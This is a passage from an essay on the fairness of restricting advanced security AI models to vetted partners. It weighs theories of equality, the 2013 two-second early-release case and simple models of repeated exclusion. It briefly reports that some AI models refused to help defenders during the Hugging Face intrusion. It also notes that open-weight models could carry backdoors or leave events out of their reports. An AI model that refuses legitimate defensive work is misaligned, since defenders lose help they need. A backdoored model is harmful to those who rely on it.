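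A rival developer may gain a lasting advantage from the restriction. EMARKETER's *OpenAI moves into UK banks as Anthropic restricts access to Mythos* suggests that early access decisions could influence which AI companies become banks' long-term partners. A bank that trains its staff on OpenAI's tools and builds them into its security procedures has less reason to switch when it can finally use Mythos. Anthropic could therefore lose customers for years because of a restriction that lasted a few months.

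Governments may also react in lasting ways. Harriet Rees, a bank executive who advises the British government on AI, told Seers that Britain should develop its own models and build relationships with AI companies in countries such as China and France. "We don't have two years here," she said. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for the US to cooperate more with other countries on the risks of frontier models. If Britain spends heavily on its own models, it won't recover that money when American ones become available.

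### Researchers and volunteers

Independent researchers can lose income for good, because companies that reward people for reporting flaws normally pay only the first person to report each one. If a Glasswing partner finds and fixes a flaw in May, a researcher who gets an equally good model in October can't claim the reward. Mosk found that independents shifted from the Glasswing firms' code to other companies' products, which is consistent with this.

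How much a shorter lag helps depends on how quickly the admitted group uses up the opportunities. Suppose it takes each remaining opportunity at a constant rate, after *m* months on average. By the time everyone else gets access, after *L* months, the share already gone is

1 − e^(−*L*/*m*).

If *m* is 12 months, cutting the lag from 12 months to four reduces the share by 55%, from 63% to 28%. If *m* is one month, the share falls only from almost 100% to 98%. Excluded researchers would then still lose nearly everything with the shorter lag, while a steady monthly benefit from withholding would fall by two thirds.

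Volunteers who already have a backlog of flaw reports lose little by not being able to generate more. Some fixes never get into a project because its maintainer is burned out or unreachable, according to Chainguard's *The Maintainer of Last Resort*. If an attacker exploits one of the reported flaws, the damage is permanent, but the volunteer needed time or money to prevent it, not access to Mythos.

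### A delay of two seconds

Even a tiny delay can remove all the value of access. The University of Michigan publishes a survey of American consumers' confidence in the economy, and surprises in it can move share prices. From 2007 to mid-2013, Thomson Reuters, which distributed the results, sold them to high-speed traders at 9:54:58 a.m., two seconds before its other customers got them. About a dozen firms had signed up, each paying more than $6,000 a month.

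Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, studied how the survey's early release affected trading in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They used millisecond-accurate trading records from January 2009 to June 2013. In the first second after the early release, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, compared with 87 a second at quiet times. When the survey was worse than economists had expected, the price fell by an average of 0.104% in that second, or about $1,040 on a $1 million position. About 89% of the fall came in the first 200 milliseconds.

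By 9:55:00, the price fully reflected the news. Other traders had the same number as the paying clients but could no longer profit from it. Halving the delay to one second would barely have helped them, and cutting it by 90%, to 200 milliseconds, would still have let the early clients take most of the advantage.

Investors without early access missed a chance to profit, but Hu and colleagues argue that the arrangement did them no harm. The early clients traded mostly with each other, and everyone who waited until 9:55:00 got an accurate price. Without the early release, prices kept drifting for several seconds after the news, and they argue that this drift gives the fastest traders an advantage over a wider group of people. Hu and colleagues compared the Michigan survey with two business surveys that had no early release, before and after Thomson Reuters ended the practice, and found that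 the early release had made prices settle faster.

Their defence depends on ordinary investors knowing about the early release and not trading during those two seconds. Many probably didn't know, because Thomson Reuters advertised the service to high-speed traders and it got wide attention only when newspapers and broadcasters covered it in June 2013. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied individual shares on the Nasdaq exchange and found that traders who bought or sold aggressively during the two seconds made substantial profits, and thought this might have raised other traders' costs. Someone who unknowingly bought from an early client at 9:54:58 could not recover the loss by reading the survey at 9:55:00.

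New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman considered two seconds more than enough time to take unfair advantage of the information. Thomson Reuters stopped the early sales in July 2013, while his office was investigating them.

Once the early sales ended, Thomson Reuters' customers all got the results at the same time, but those with faster computers could still act on them first. Releasing an AI model to everyone at once has the same limitation. A prepared team such as Mozilla's can use a new model almost immediately, while an unprepared company given access on the same day starts months behind.

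### Emergency access

A developer could give people with urgent needs short-term access without releasing the model to everyone. This would reduce the losses that later access can't repair. Most of the remaining losses would fall on people whose work can wait, and those losses would shrink roughly in line with the lag. Emergency access would therefore bring the losses from withholding closer to what the equal-shrinkage claim predicts.

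Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, says no frontier provider offers incident responders a verified way around safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. OpenAI did already have its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but it added Hugging Face only after the break-in. Earlier membership might not have helped, since the models that refused may have belonged to another company.

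Checking who is asking would be difficult, because an intruder who controls a company's network may also control its staff's email accounts and could request emergency access in their name. The developer would need to confirm the request some other way, perhaps by phoning a person it already knew. The security company Forescout observes that defenders already have limited capacity to verify things during an incident. If the check took two days, half of a four-day intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be over before help arrived.

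Companies could register before they need help, so the developer would only have to confirm that an emergency was real. Banks and hospital groups might register, but small organisations that don't expect an attack probably wouldn't. Registered accounts would also be worth stealing, because each could unlock a restricted model.

The developer could reduce the danger by offering a narrower service. A responder would upload a log and receive a timeline of the attack and a list of stolen passwords, but could not ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's scanning service for Enterprise customers already limits direct access in a similar way. However, the victim would have to send the log to an outside company during a break-in, and Hugging Face valued GLM-5.2 partly because it kept this information in-house. The victim's staff could first replace each password with a label. The model could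 still trace where the attacker had used each password, but preparing the log would take some time.

### A model kept ready

Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Lee gives the same advice: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Defenders need nobody's approval to use such a model, and if they have tested it on similar data and keep the same version, its safeguards won't change unexpectedly during an emergency.

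Small organisations may struggle to afford a large server to run their own model. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be enough for those without one. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four Sparks, small Nvidia desktop computers, but gave no test results. Even affordable hardware needs someone who can set it up and maintain it. Several hospitals or charities could share a system or pay an incident-response firm to keep one ready, though an attack on many of them at once could overwhelm either arrangement.

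The model may also have hidden flaws. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors that someone might exploit later, but points out that banning them would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused to help. Running the model on a machine without internet access would make it harder for a backdoor to leak data. The model could still omit an important event from its report, so staff would need to check a sample of the log themselves.

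A model kept ready can only provide abilities that have already spread. Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2 against more capable attacking models, but a defender who must find an unknown flaw before an attacker does may need the strongest model available. Early admission to the restricted model is a better remedy for that defender.

A developer that can vet only a few applicants at a time could start with those who would lose something permanently, such as incident responders and operators of essential services, and vet companies with routine projects later. The partial return of Mythos 5 in June roughly followed this order by starting with organisations that defend critical infrastructure. But it covered only American organisations, so a power company or hospital abroad with an equally urgent need had to wait.

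## Is a shorter exclusion a smaller unfairness?

Suppose a hospital in Chicago and a hospital in Nairobi apply for access to a restricted model on the same day, with equally good security and equally good reasons. The developer accepts the Chicago hospital and rejects the Nairobi one because it is in Kenya. An open-weight substitute comes out a week later, and nobody attacks either hospital in the meantime. The Nairobi hospital has lost almost nothing, but its staff can still complain that the developer treated them unfairly.

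An exclusion can also cause a large loss without seeming unfair to most people. For example, a security firm whose founder was convicted of extortion might lose its biggest contract because an AI developer refuses it access.

A shorter lag reduces many losses, but it may not reduce the unfairness. That depends on what makes an exclusion unfair, which philosophers disagree about. Most of their theories are about people rather than organisations, so applying them to a hospital or a bank means considering the people who work there or depend on it.

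### Whole lives and single months

Many egalitarians compare people's whole lives. According to Kappel's *Equality, Priority, and Time* (1997), John Rawls, Ronald Dworkin and Thomas Nagel all did so. One reason, explained in Cass's *Relational and Distributive Equality* (2023), is that people are responsible for choices whose results appear much later. A student may be poorer than a working friend at 20 and richer at 40 without any injustice. It is also hard to pick a period shorter than a life without being arbitrary.

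Four months is about 0.4% of an 80-year life. If a software maintainer catches up after four months and the wait has no lasting effects, the inequality between that maintainer and one with early access is tiny. It is larger if the wait makes a young researcher miss the discovery that would have started a career. The wait could reduce inequality if the excluded person has had a much better life than those with access.

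Dennis McKerlie challenged this way of comparing people in *Equality and Time* (1989). In one version of his example, two castes take turns dominating each other for twenty years at a time. Larry Temkin, in *Inequality* (1993), imagined one man who is healthy, rich and loved while another begs in the street, until they change places after forty years. In both cases everyone's life is equally good overall, but at every moment some people are much worse off than others, and many readers think that is wrong.

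One response is to compare people during the same months as well as over their lives. A bank employee who had Mythos in April and a credit union employee who didn't were unequal in April, and the second employee's access in August doesn't cancel that. On this view, a four-month exclusion isn't negligible just because lives are long, but it is a smaller inequality than a twelve-month one. If we add up the inequality month by month, four months count a third as much as twelve.

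The choice of period remains a problem. Jecker (2023) discusses an objection that the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure acknowledged: any period contains shorter ones, and nothing tells us which to use. A four-month exclusion fills a four-month period but only a sixtieth of a twenty-year one.

Kappel's solution is to stop comparing people and give more weight to benefits for the badly off, which is known as the priority view. McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, also argued that priority for the badly off is easier to apply to particular times than equality is. On the priority view, what the bank has is irrelevant. Whether the lag is four months or twelve, patients have a strong case for help while an intruder has shut down their clinic's records, and a comfortable programmer who wants to tidy some code has a weak one.

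Others think people should have enough at every stage of life. Cass compares two lives, scoring each person's ability to live autonomously from 0 to 5. One person scores 2 for the first half of life and 3 for the second, while the other scores 5 and then 0. Both lives add up to 5, but the second person spends half a lifetime without the basic conditions for autonomy, and Cass argues that the good half doesn't make up for this. Lacking Mythos for four months leaves almost nobody at zero. But an attack that stops an office from paying disability benefits could leave some people close to zero, and protecting the office better by August would not make up for what they went through in May.

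### Claims that cannot wait

On John Broome's account in *Fairness* (1990), a very short delay can be seriously unfair. Broome defines a claim as a duty owed to a particular person to give them some good. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that claims create two separate requirements. We should satisfy them, and we should satisfy them in proportion to their strength. Only the second requirement concerns fairness.

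Not everyone who would benefit from a model has a claim to it. A developer doesn't owe a stranger access merely because the model would save the stranger time. Open-source maintainers may have a better claim, since developers train models on public code and those models make it easier to attack the maintainers' software. Broome allows that claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, but he gives no complete list.

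Whether a shorter wait is less unfair also depends on what the excluded party has a claim to. Access in August satisfies a clinic's claim to use the model at some point, but not a claim to help against an intruder who is in its network in April. Suppose a developer can offer 100 hours of help in April, and the clinic's claim is four times as strong as that of a company that wants a routine audit. Proportional treatment gives the clinic 80 hours and the company 20. If the company gets all 100 in April and the clinic gets 100 in August, they have received the same number of hours, but the clinic has received none of the help it had a claim to. Shortening the wait from four months to four weeks doesn't help the clinic if the intruder leaves after four days.

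On Broome's account, fairness is purely comparative, so a developer that gives a model to nobody treats equal claims with perfect fairness, however long it waits. Anthropic could be accused of unfairness only once it admitted some organisations to Project Glasswing and not others. But giving Mythos Preview to nobody would have left thousands of flaws in place. Broome accepts that other considerations can outweigh fairness, and Piller gives the example of a doctor who can treat either one patient or two others and should certainly treat someone. Glasswing could likewise have been unfair to some applicants and still have been the right decision.

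Competitors may see this differently. Piller mentions two firms that would each rather have a public resource go unused than go to the other. An excluded bank might feel the same about Mythos if it expects criminals to target it more because the admitted banks have made repairs.

### What exclusion expresses

Elizabeth Anderson rejects the idea that equality is mainly about dividing goods. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she argues that the aim is to end oppression and create a community whose members relate to each other as equals. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council describes one kind of inequality that such a community would lack, a hierarchy of standing. In such a hierarchy, people making decisions give weight to the interests of some and give much less weight, or none, to the interests of the rest.

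Whether an exclusion implies that people are inferior depends on the reason for it. Excluding applicants because there hasn't been time to check their applications doesn't imply this, but excluding them because of their country may well do so. In that case, the implication is the same whether the exclusion lasts four months or twelve.

Gorsky (2026) makes a complaint of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*. No African government, network operator or university was among the named organisations with access to Mythos, although criminals already use AI to defraud African mobile-money customers. Gorsky emphasises that this was not because Africans had failed to apply or negotiate, and that no decision by an African government could change it. Anthropic hasn't named most of the organisations it has admitted, including roughly 150 that it added in June, so there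 could be an African member among them. Still, a hospital in Nairobi that doesn't know of any way to apply has reason to think nobody considered it.

Duration has some bearing on relations between people. Cass gives the example of two flatmates who take turns doing all the housework, a year at a time, because it is more efficient. One is always serving the other, but they can still relate as equals because they agreed to the arrangement, both know the reason for it, and they will swap. An exclusion with a published reason and a firm end date shares some of these features, but the excluded users didn't agree to it and won't get a turn with early access while the vetted users wait.

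Power over someone can also outlast its use. Cass argues that a master dominates a servant if the master may interfere with the servant's basic liberties at will, even if fear of a later reversal stops the master from doing so. Losing a model is much less serious than losing freedom of movement, but the threat of it can persist in the same way. In June, the US government cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5, a decision that sent shockwaves through the technology industry, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026). Although access was restored after 18 days, foreign customers had learned that they were still vulnerable to being cut off again.

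Anderson's theory doesn't entitle everyone to the best available model. It guarantees citizens effective access to the conditions of their freedom "at all times", but Anderson deliberately limits the range of goods that society provides collectively. The theory is also based on what citizens of a democratic state owe each other, so it is unclear how much of this a private company owes to people in other countries.

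### Do the worst off gain?

The philosopher John Rawls thought societies should distribute "primary goods" fairly. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes these as all-purpose means that people need to pursue their aims, whatever those are. Money is one example. A model that can write letters, check contracts and explain a diagnosis seems closer to money than to a specialised tool, while a model's ability to write exploits is useful for relatively few aims.

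*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposal called universal basic agency, which treats access to AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with many steps on someone's behalf, as a primary good. The proposal would guarantee everyone an agent of sufficient quality, though some people could still have better agents or more of them. Someone with Fable 5.2 is probably above any reasonable baseline, so the proposal gives a weak objection to withholding Mythos 5.2 for four months, but a much stronger one to cutting off Fable altogether.

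Rawls also held that society owes people equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, at every moment. But he distinguished having a liberty from its worth, meaning how much a person can do with it. A journalist without access to a restricted model might be able to do slightly less with freedom of speech, but would still have it.

Rawls allowed other inequalities only if they left the worst-off group with more primary goods than any alternative would. He meant this for the main institutions of a society, not for one company's release decisions, but it suggests a useful test. Suppose public release would leave clinic patients with 50 units of primary goods and customers of large banks with 55. Giving only the banks access would leave the patients with 52, because the banks' repairs to shared software protect the clinics, and the customers with 70. The gap grows from 5 to 18, but the patients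 gain, so the restriction is better than public release by this test. The restriction still fails if giving the banks access and also paying somebody to protect the clinics would leave the patients with 56.

A shorter lag can make the restriction worse for the patients than public release. If attackers catch up before the repairs reach the clinics, the patients might end up with 49 under the restriction.

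Evidence from Glasswing suggests that the benefits are real but uneven. According to Mosk, the firms with access disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws as before, relative to Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws just as quickly. Anyone who uses the firms' software and installs the updates may be safer, although attackers still exploited as many of its flaws as before.

The people who most need protection may benefit little from the restriction. Anthropic's rules exclude Huawei, which built an estimated 70% of Africa's 4G networks, according to Gorsky. A farmer in Ethiopia who keeps savings in a mobile-money account depends partly on equipment from firms that could not join Glasswing. Repairs to American software don't fix that equipment, so anyone who argues that the restriction benefits the worst off has to show that they use the software it makes safer.

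### Comparing one person's complaint with another's

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare that person's objection with the objections other individuals would have to the alternatives. We don't add up many small objections to outweigh one large one.

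Suppose withholding a model for a year costs each of a thousand researchers 5 units of income, while releasing it would lead to attacks on hospitals that do 1,000 units of harm to each of ten patients. Each patient's complaint is far stronger than any researcher's, and the researchers can't combine their losses, so the developer should withhold the model.

If the lag shortens to four months, each researcher loses only about 1.7 units. Withholding also prevents fewer attacks, perhaps three instead of ten, but without it each of those three patients would still suffer 1,000 units of harm. The strongest complaint against release stays the same while the complaints against withholding shrink, so a shorter lag strengthens the case for withholding until there are no attacks left to prevent.

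But excluded users can include hospitals. If lacking the model leaves a clinic unable to stop an intruder, a patient there may also suffer 1,000 units of harm, and a shorter lag doesn't reduce that patient's complaint either. The complaints on each side are then equally strong. Scanlon thinks the number of people on each side can matter in such ties, so the question is whether withholding saves more patients than it harms.

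The complaint against release is also weaker if withholding would only have delayed the attack from April to August. But that delay may matter a great deal to a patient who will leave the hospital in June, before the later attack.

Philosophers in Scanlon's tradition also disagree about whether to judge complaints by the loss each person risks or by the loss someone will actually suffer. Nobody knows in advance which ten patients will suffer. If they come from a million people who face equal risks, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 1,000 units, an expected loss of 0.01. A researcher who is certain to lose 5 units therefore has a much stronger complaint if expected losses are what count, while the patients have the stronger complaint if actual losses do. Choosing between these views affects the verdict far more than cutting the lag from twelve months to four, which reduces each researcher's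 loss and each patient's expected loss by the same proportion.

### When the reason shrinks faster than the complaint

A four-month exclusion can burden a person less than a year-long one and still be the only one of the two that is unfair. An exclusion needs a justification, and shortening it may weaken that justification more than it reduces the burden.

A defender who needs a year on average to complete a five-step repair has a 40% chance of finishing in time if attackers' average wait is twelve months, but only a 5% chance if it is three. If the repair would prevent 100 units of harm, its expected benefit falls from 40 units to 5. If excluded users lose 2 units a month, their burden falls from 24 units to 6. The developer can justify the longer exclusion to those users because their loss of 24 units prevents an expected 40 units of harm. The shorter exclusion burdens them only a quarter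 as much, but the developer no longer has a good enough reason to impose it, because they would give up 6 units to prevent 5.

If a defender needs only a month, the benefit falls from 92 units to 72 and the burden falls from 24 to 6. The excluded users then have less to complain about in both respects.

Suppose a developer keeps its restriction for two months after an equivalent open-weight model comes out, and excluded users lose only the few hours it takes to set up the alternative. If attackers can use the alternative just as easily, the restriction prevents nothing, and the developer can't justify even this trivial loss on grounds of safety. The size of the loss affects how urgently the developer should lift the restriction and what it might owe in compensation, but a small loss still needs a justification.

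One objection is that companies don't need a reason to turn customers away, and a developer may prefer to sell to banks. That may be its right where no law forbids it, but then the restriction is a commercial decision and the developer shouldn't describe it as a safety measure. If a company asks people to accept a burden for the public's protection, they can reasonably ask whether that burden still protects anybody.

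A more practical objection is that developers can't reassess every restriction every day. If a review burdens staff by 3 units and the leftover restriction burdens users by 1, leaving it in place until the next scheduled review seems reasonable. This excuses some delay but not the lack of a review date, particularly for a company that has publicly predicted that others will catch up within 6 to 12 months.

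### Always one model behind

Developers withhold more than one capability. Suppose a developer releases a more capable restricted model every four months, and excluded users get an equivalent from someone else four months after each release. Over three years, the two groups would have the following models.

| Months | Vetted users' best model | Excluded users' best model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Model 1 | Model 0 |
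| 5–8 | Model 2 | Model 1 |
| 9–12 | Model 3 | Model 2 |
| … | … | … |
| 33–36 | Model 9 | Model 8 |

Each exclusion ends on time. But there are nine in a row, and if the same people are excluded each time, they are behind for all 36 months.

More generally, let *g* be the number of months between restricted models and *L* the lag in months. Excluded users are on average *L*/*g* models behind. The share of time they spend behind is also *L*/*g*, up to a maximum of 100%. If *g* is 4, cutting the lag from twelve months to four reduces the average gap from three models to one, as the equal-shrinkage claim would suggest, but excluded users are still always behind. They catch up between releases only if the lag is below four months. With a two-month lag, they are behind half the time.

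This is close to what happened. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models still hadn't matched Mythos Preview in October. Anyone who relied on open-weight models for the hardest security work was therefore behind throughout, though public closed models narrowed the gap for people who could use them.

Repetition removes the main reason for thinking that a brief exclusion hardly matters over a whole life. Four months is a tiny part of a 40-year career, but 120 exclusions of four months each would fill it. Repetition also makes it more plausible that the people excluded have low standing. A security researcher who waits once may blame a backlog of applications, but after the ninth wait can reasonably conclude that the developer has no plan to admit people like them.

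The advantages can also build up. If a vetted company gains 2% in revenue from each head start and keeps it, nine head starts put it about 20% ahead of an otherwise identical excluded company. Sharp and colleagues warn that AI agents could make early advantages compound in this way. They also point out that existing law is poorly suited to disadvantages that accumulate from many small differences rather than from one clear wrong. A court that looked at any single four-month delay might find nothing worth correcting.

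Even if a developer justified each restriction separately, the series can do harm that no single restriction does. Suppose there is a new exclusion every four months, and each one prevents 2 units more harm than it does to excluded users at the time. Suppose also that being permanently behind does those users another 3 units of harm every four months, because customers stop considering them for important work. Each exclusion looks worthwhile by itself, but the policy as a whole does a net 1 unit of harm every four months.

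Some proposals would make this kind of gap permanent by design. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends narrowing access as systems become more capable and potentially harmful. Anyone could use the least capable systems, even anonymously. Identified users could have considerably more powerful ones, and only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier, and only for approved purposes. It also recommends against locking down systems that pose little risk. Since the frontier keeps moving, a person who never qualifies for the top tier will get each model only after better ones have replaced it. Safety may justify this, but supporters should then defend it as a lasting difference in what people may use rather than as a series of short delays.

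### Does it matter if everyone's level rises?

A good reply to the argument from repetition is that excluded users' models keep improving too. In the table, these users go from Model 0 to Model 8 in three years, and after the first four months they have everything that vetted users had at the start. If Model 8 helps a doctor find a diagnosis or a small charity write its accounts, it helps just as much when somebody else has Model 9. On the priority view, and on the view that people should have enough, a steadily rising level matters most.

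The reply works for uses where the benefit doesn't depend on what others have. It works less well when people compete for the same contract or the same reward for reporting a flaw. Sharp and colleagues think such contests will become more common as people's agents negotiate and bid against each other directly. If agents haggle over the price of a house, a buyer with Model 8 may do worse against a seller with Model 9 than if neither side had AI.

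Security is a mixed case, because excluded users are also competing with attackers. Suppose attackers and excluded users get each model at the same time, moving together from Model 0 to Model 8. Vetted users always have four months to find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model, but excluded users get no such lead. Excluded users end up with much better tools, but may be no safer than before. They become safer only if defenders benefit more than attackers when both have the same model, or if vetted users repair software that everyone shares.

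### Would fair vetting solve the problem?

How unfair an exclusion is depends as much on who is excluded as on how long it lasts. Mosk notes that Anthropic's restrictions on firms in China and Russia predate Mythos Preview, and that in September 2025 the company extended them to firms majority-owned from unsupported regions, wherever those firms operate. Because a Chinese firm is also excluded from Anthropic's public models, its wait doesn't end when a model becomes widely available in the United States, but only when another provider offers a substitute.

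A developer may learn something about risk from an applicant's nationality, since some governments can force companies to hand over technology, but it learns little about the individual applicant. Suppose 1 in 100 applicants from one country would pass a model on to a hostile government, compared with 1 in 1,000 from another. The first group is ten times as risky, yet rejecting all of it turns away 99 honest applicants for every dishonest one. That might still be justified if the possible harm is great enough and no better check exists. If the developer could check each applicant's ownership, security and purpose at modest cost, it would find the blanket rejection much harder to justify to the 99 honest applicants.

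An applicant's size can have a similar effect. Accreditation or a record of public discoveries is some evidence of competence, but a skilled new company can't meet a requirement for either quickly. Random vetting mistakes would affect different applicants each time, but a rule like this wrongly excludes the same applicants from every model, so their temporary exclusions become a permanent one.

A lottery would spread the burden more evenly. Broome holds that when people have equal claims to a good, a lottery is less fair than giving it to nobody but fairer than simply choosing one of them, because a lottery gives each person an equal chance. If a developer has places for half of its equally qualified applicants and holds a new draw for each of nine models, an applicant has a 1 in 512 chance of missing out every time. Under a fixed rule that always favours the same half, the other half misses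 out all nine times.

Under a rotating lottery, a team that loses access every few months can't build up experience as Mozilla's engineers did. Rotation also means more people handle the model, which gives thieves more targets. A developer could keep permanent places for organisations that maintain the most widely used software and draw lots for the rest. It could also publish its reasons for rejections, let applicants appeal, and reserve some places for people it has turned away.

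Fair vetting still can't justify a restriction that protects nobody. If attackers can already download a model, even a perfectly fair lottery for access to it would only spread a pointless burden evenly. Vetting also doesn't help people who qualify but can't pay. O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, describes running short of AI usage despite a comfortable middle-class life. Someone on a much lower income may be unable to afford a model's most expensive uses long after it goes on general sale.

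It also cannot supply the staff that a newly admitted organisation would need. Gorsky cites 2023 figures of 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in Nigeria and 482,985 in the United States, and notes that Africa has 18% of the world's people but under 1% of its data-centre capacity. Training specialists and building data centres takes years, even if models spread in months. Gorsky therefore recommends arrangements that African countries could join quickly, such as sharing information about threats and negotiating partnerships with the companies that hold the models. A hospital in Nairobi with nobody to run a model might benefit more from a partner that scans its systems and helps to fix them than from approval to use the model itself.
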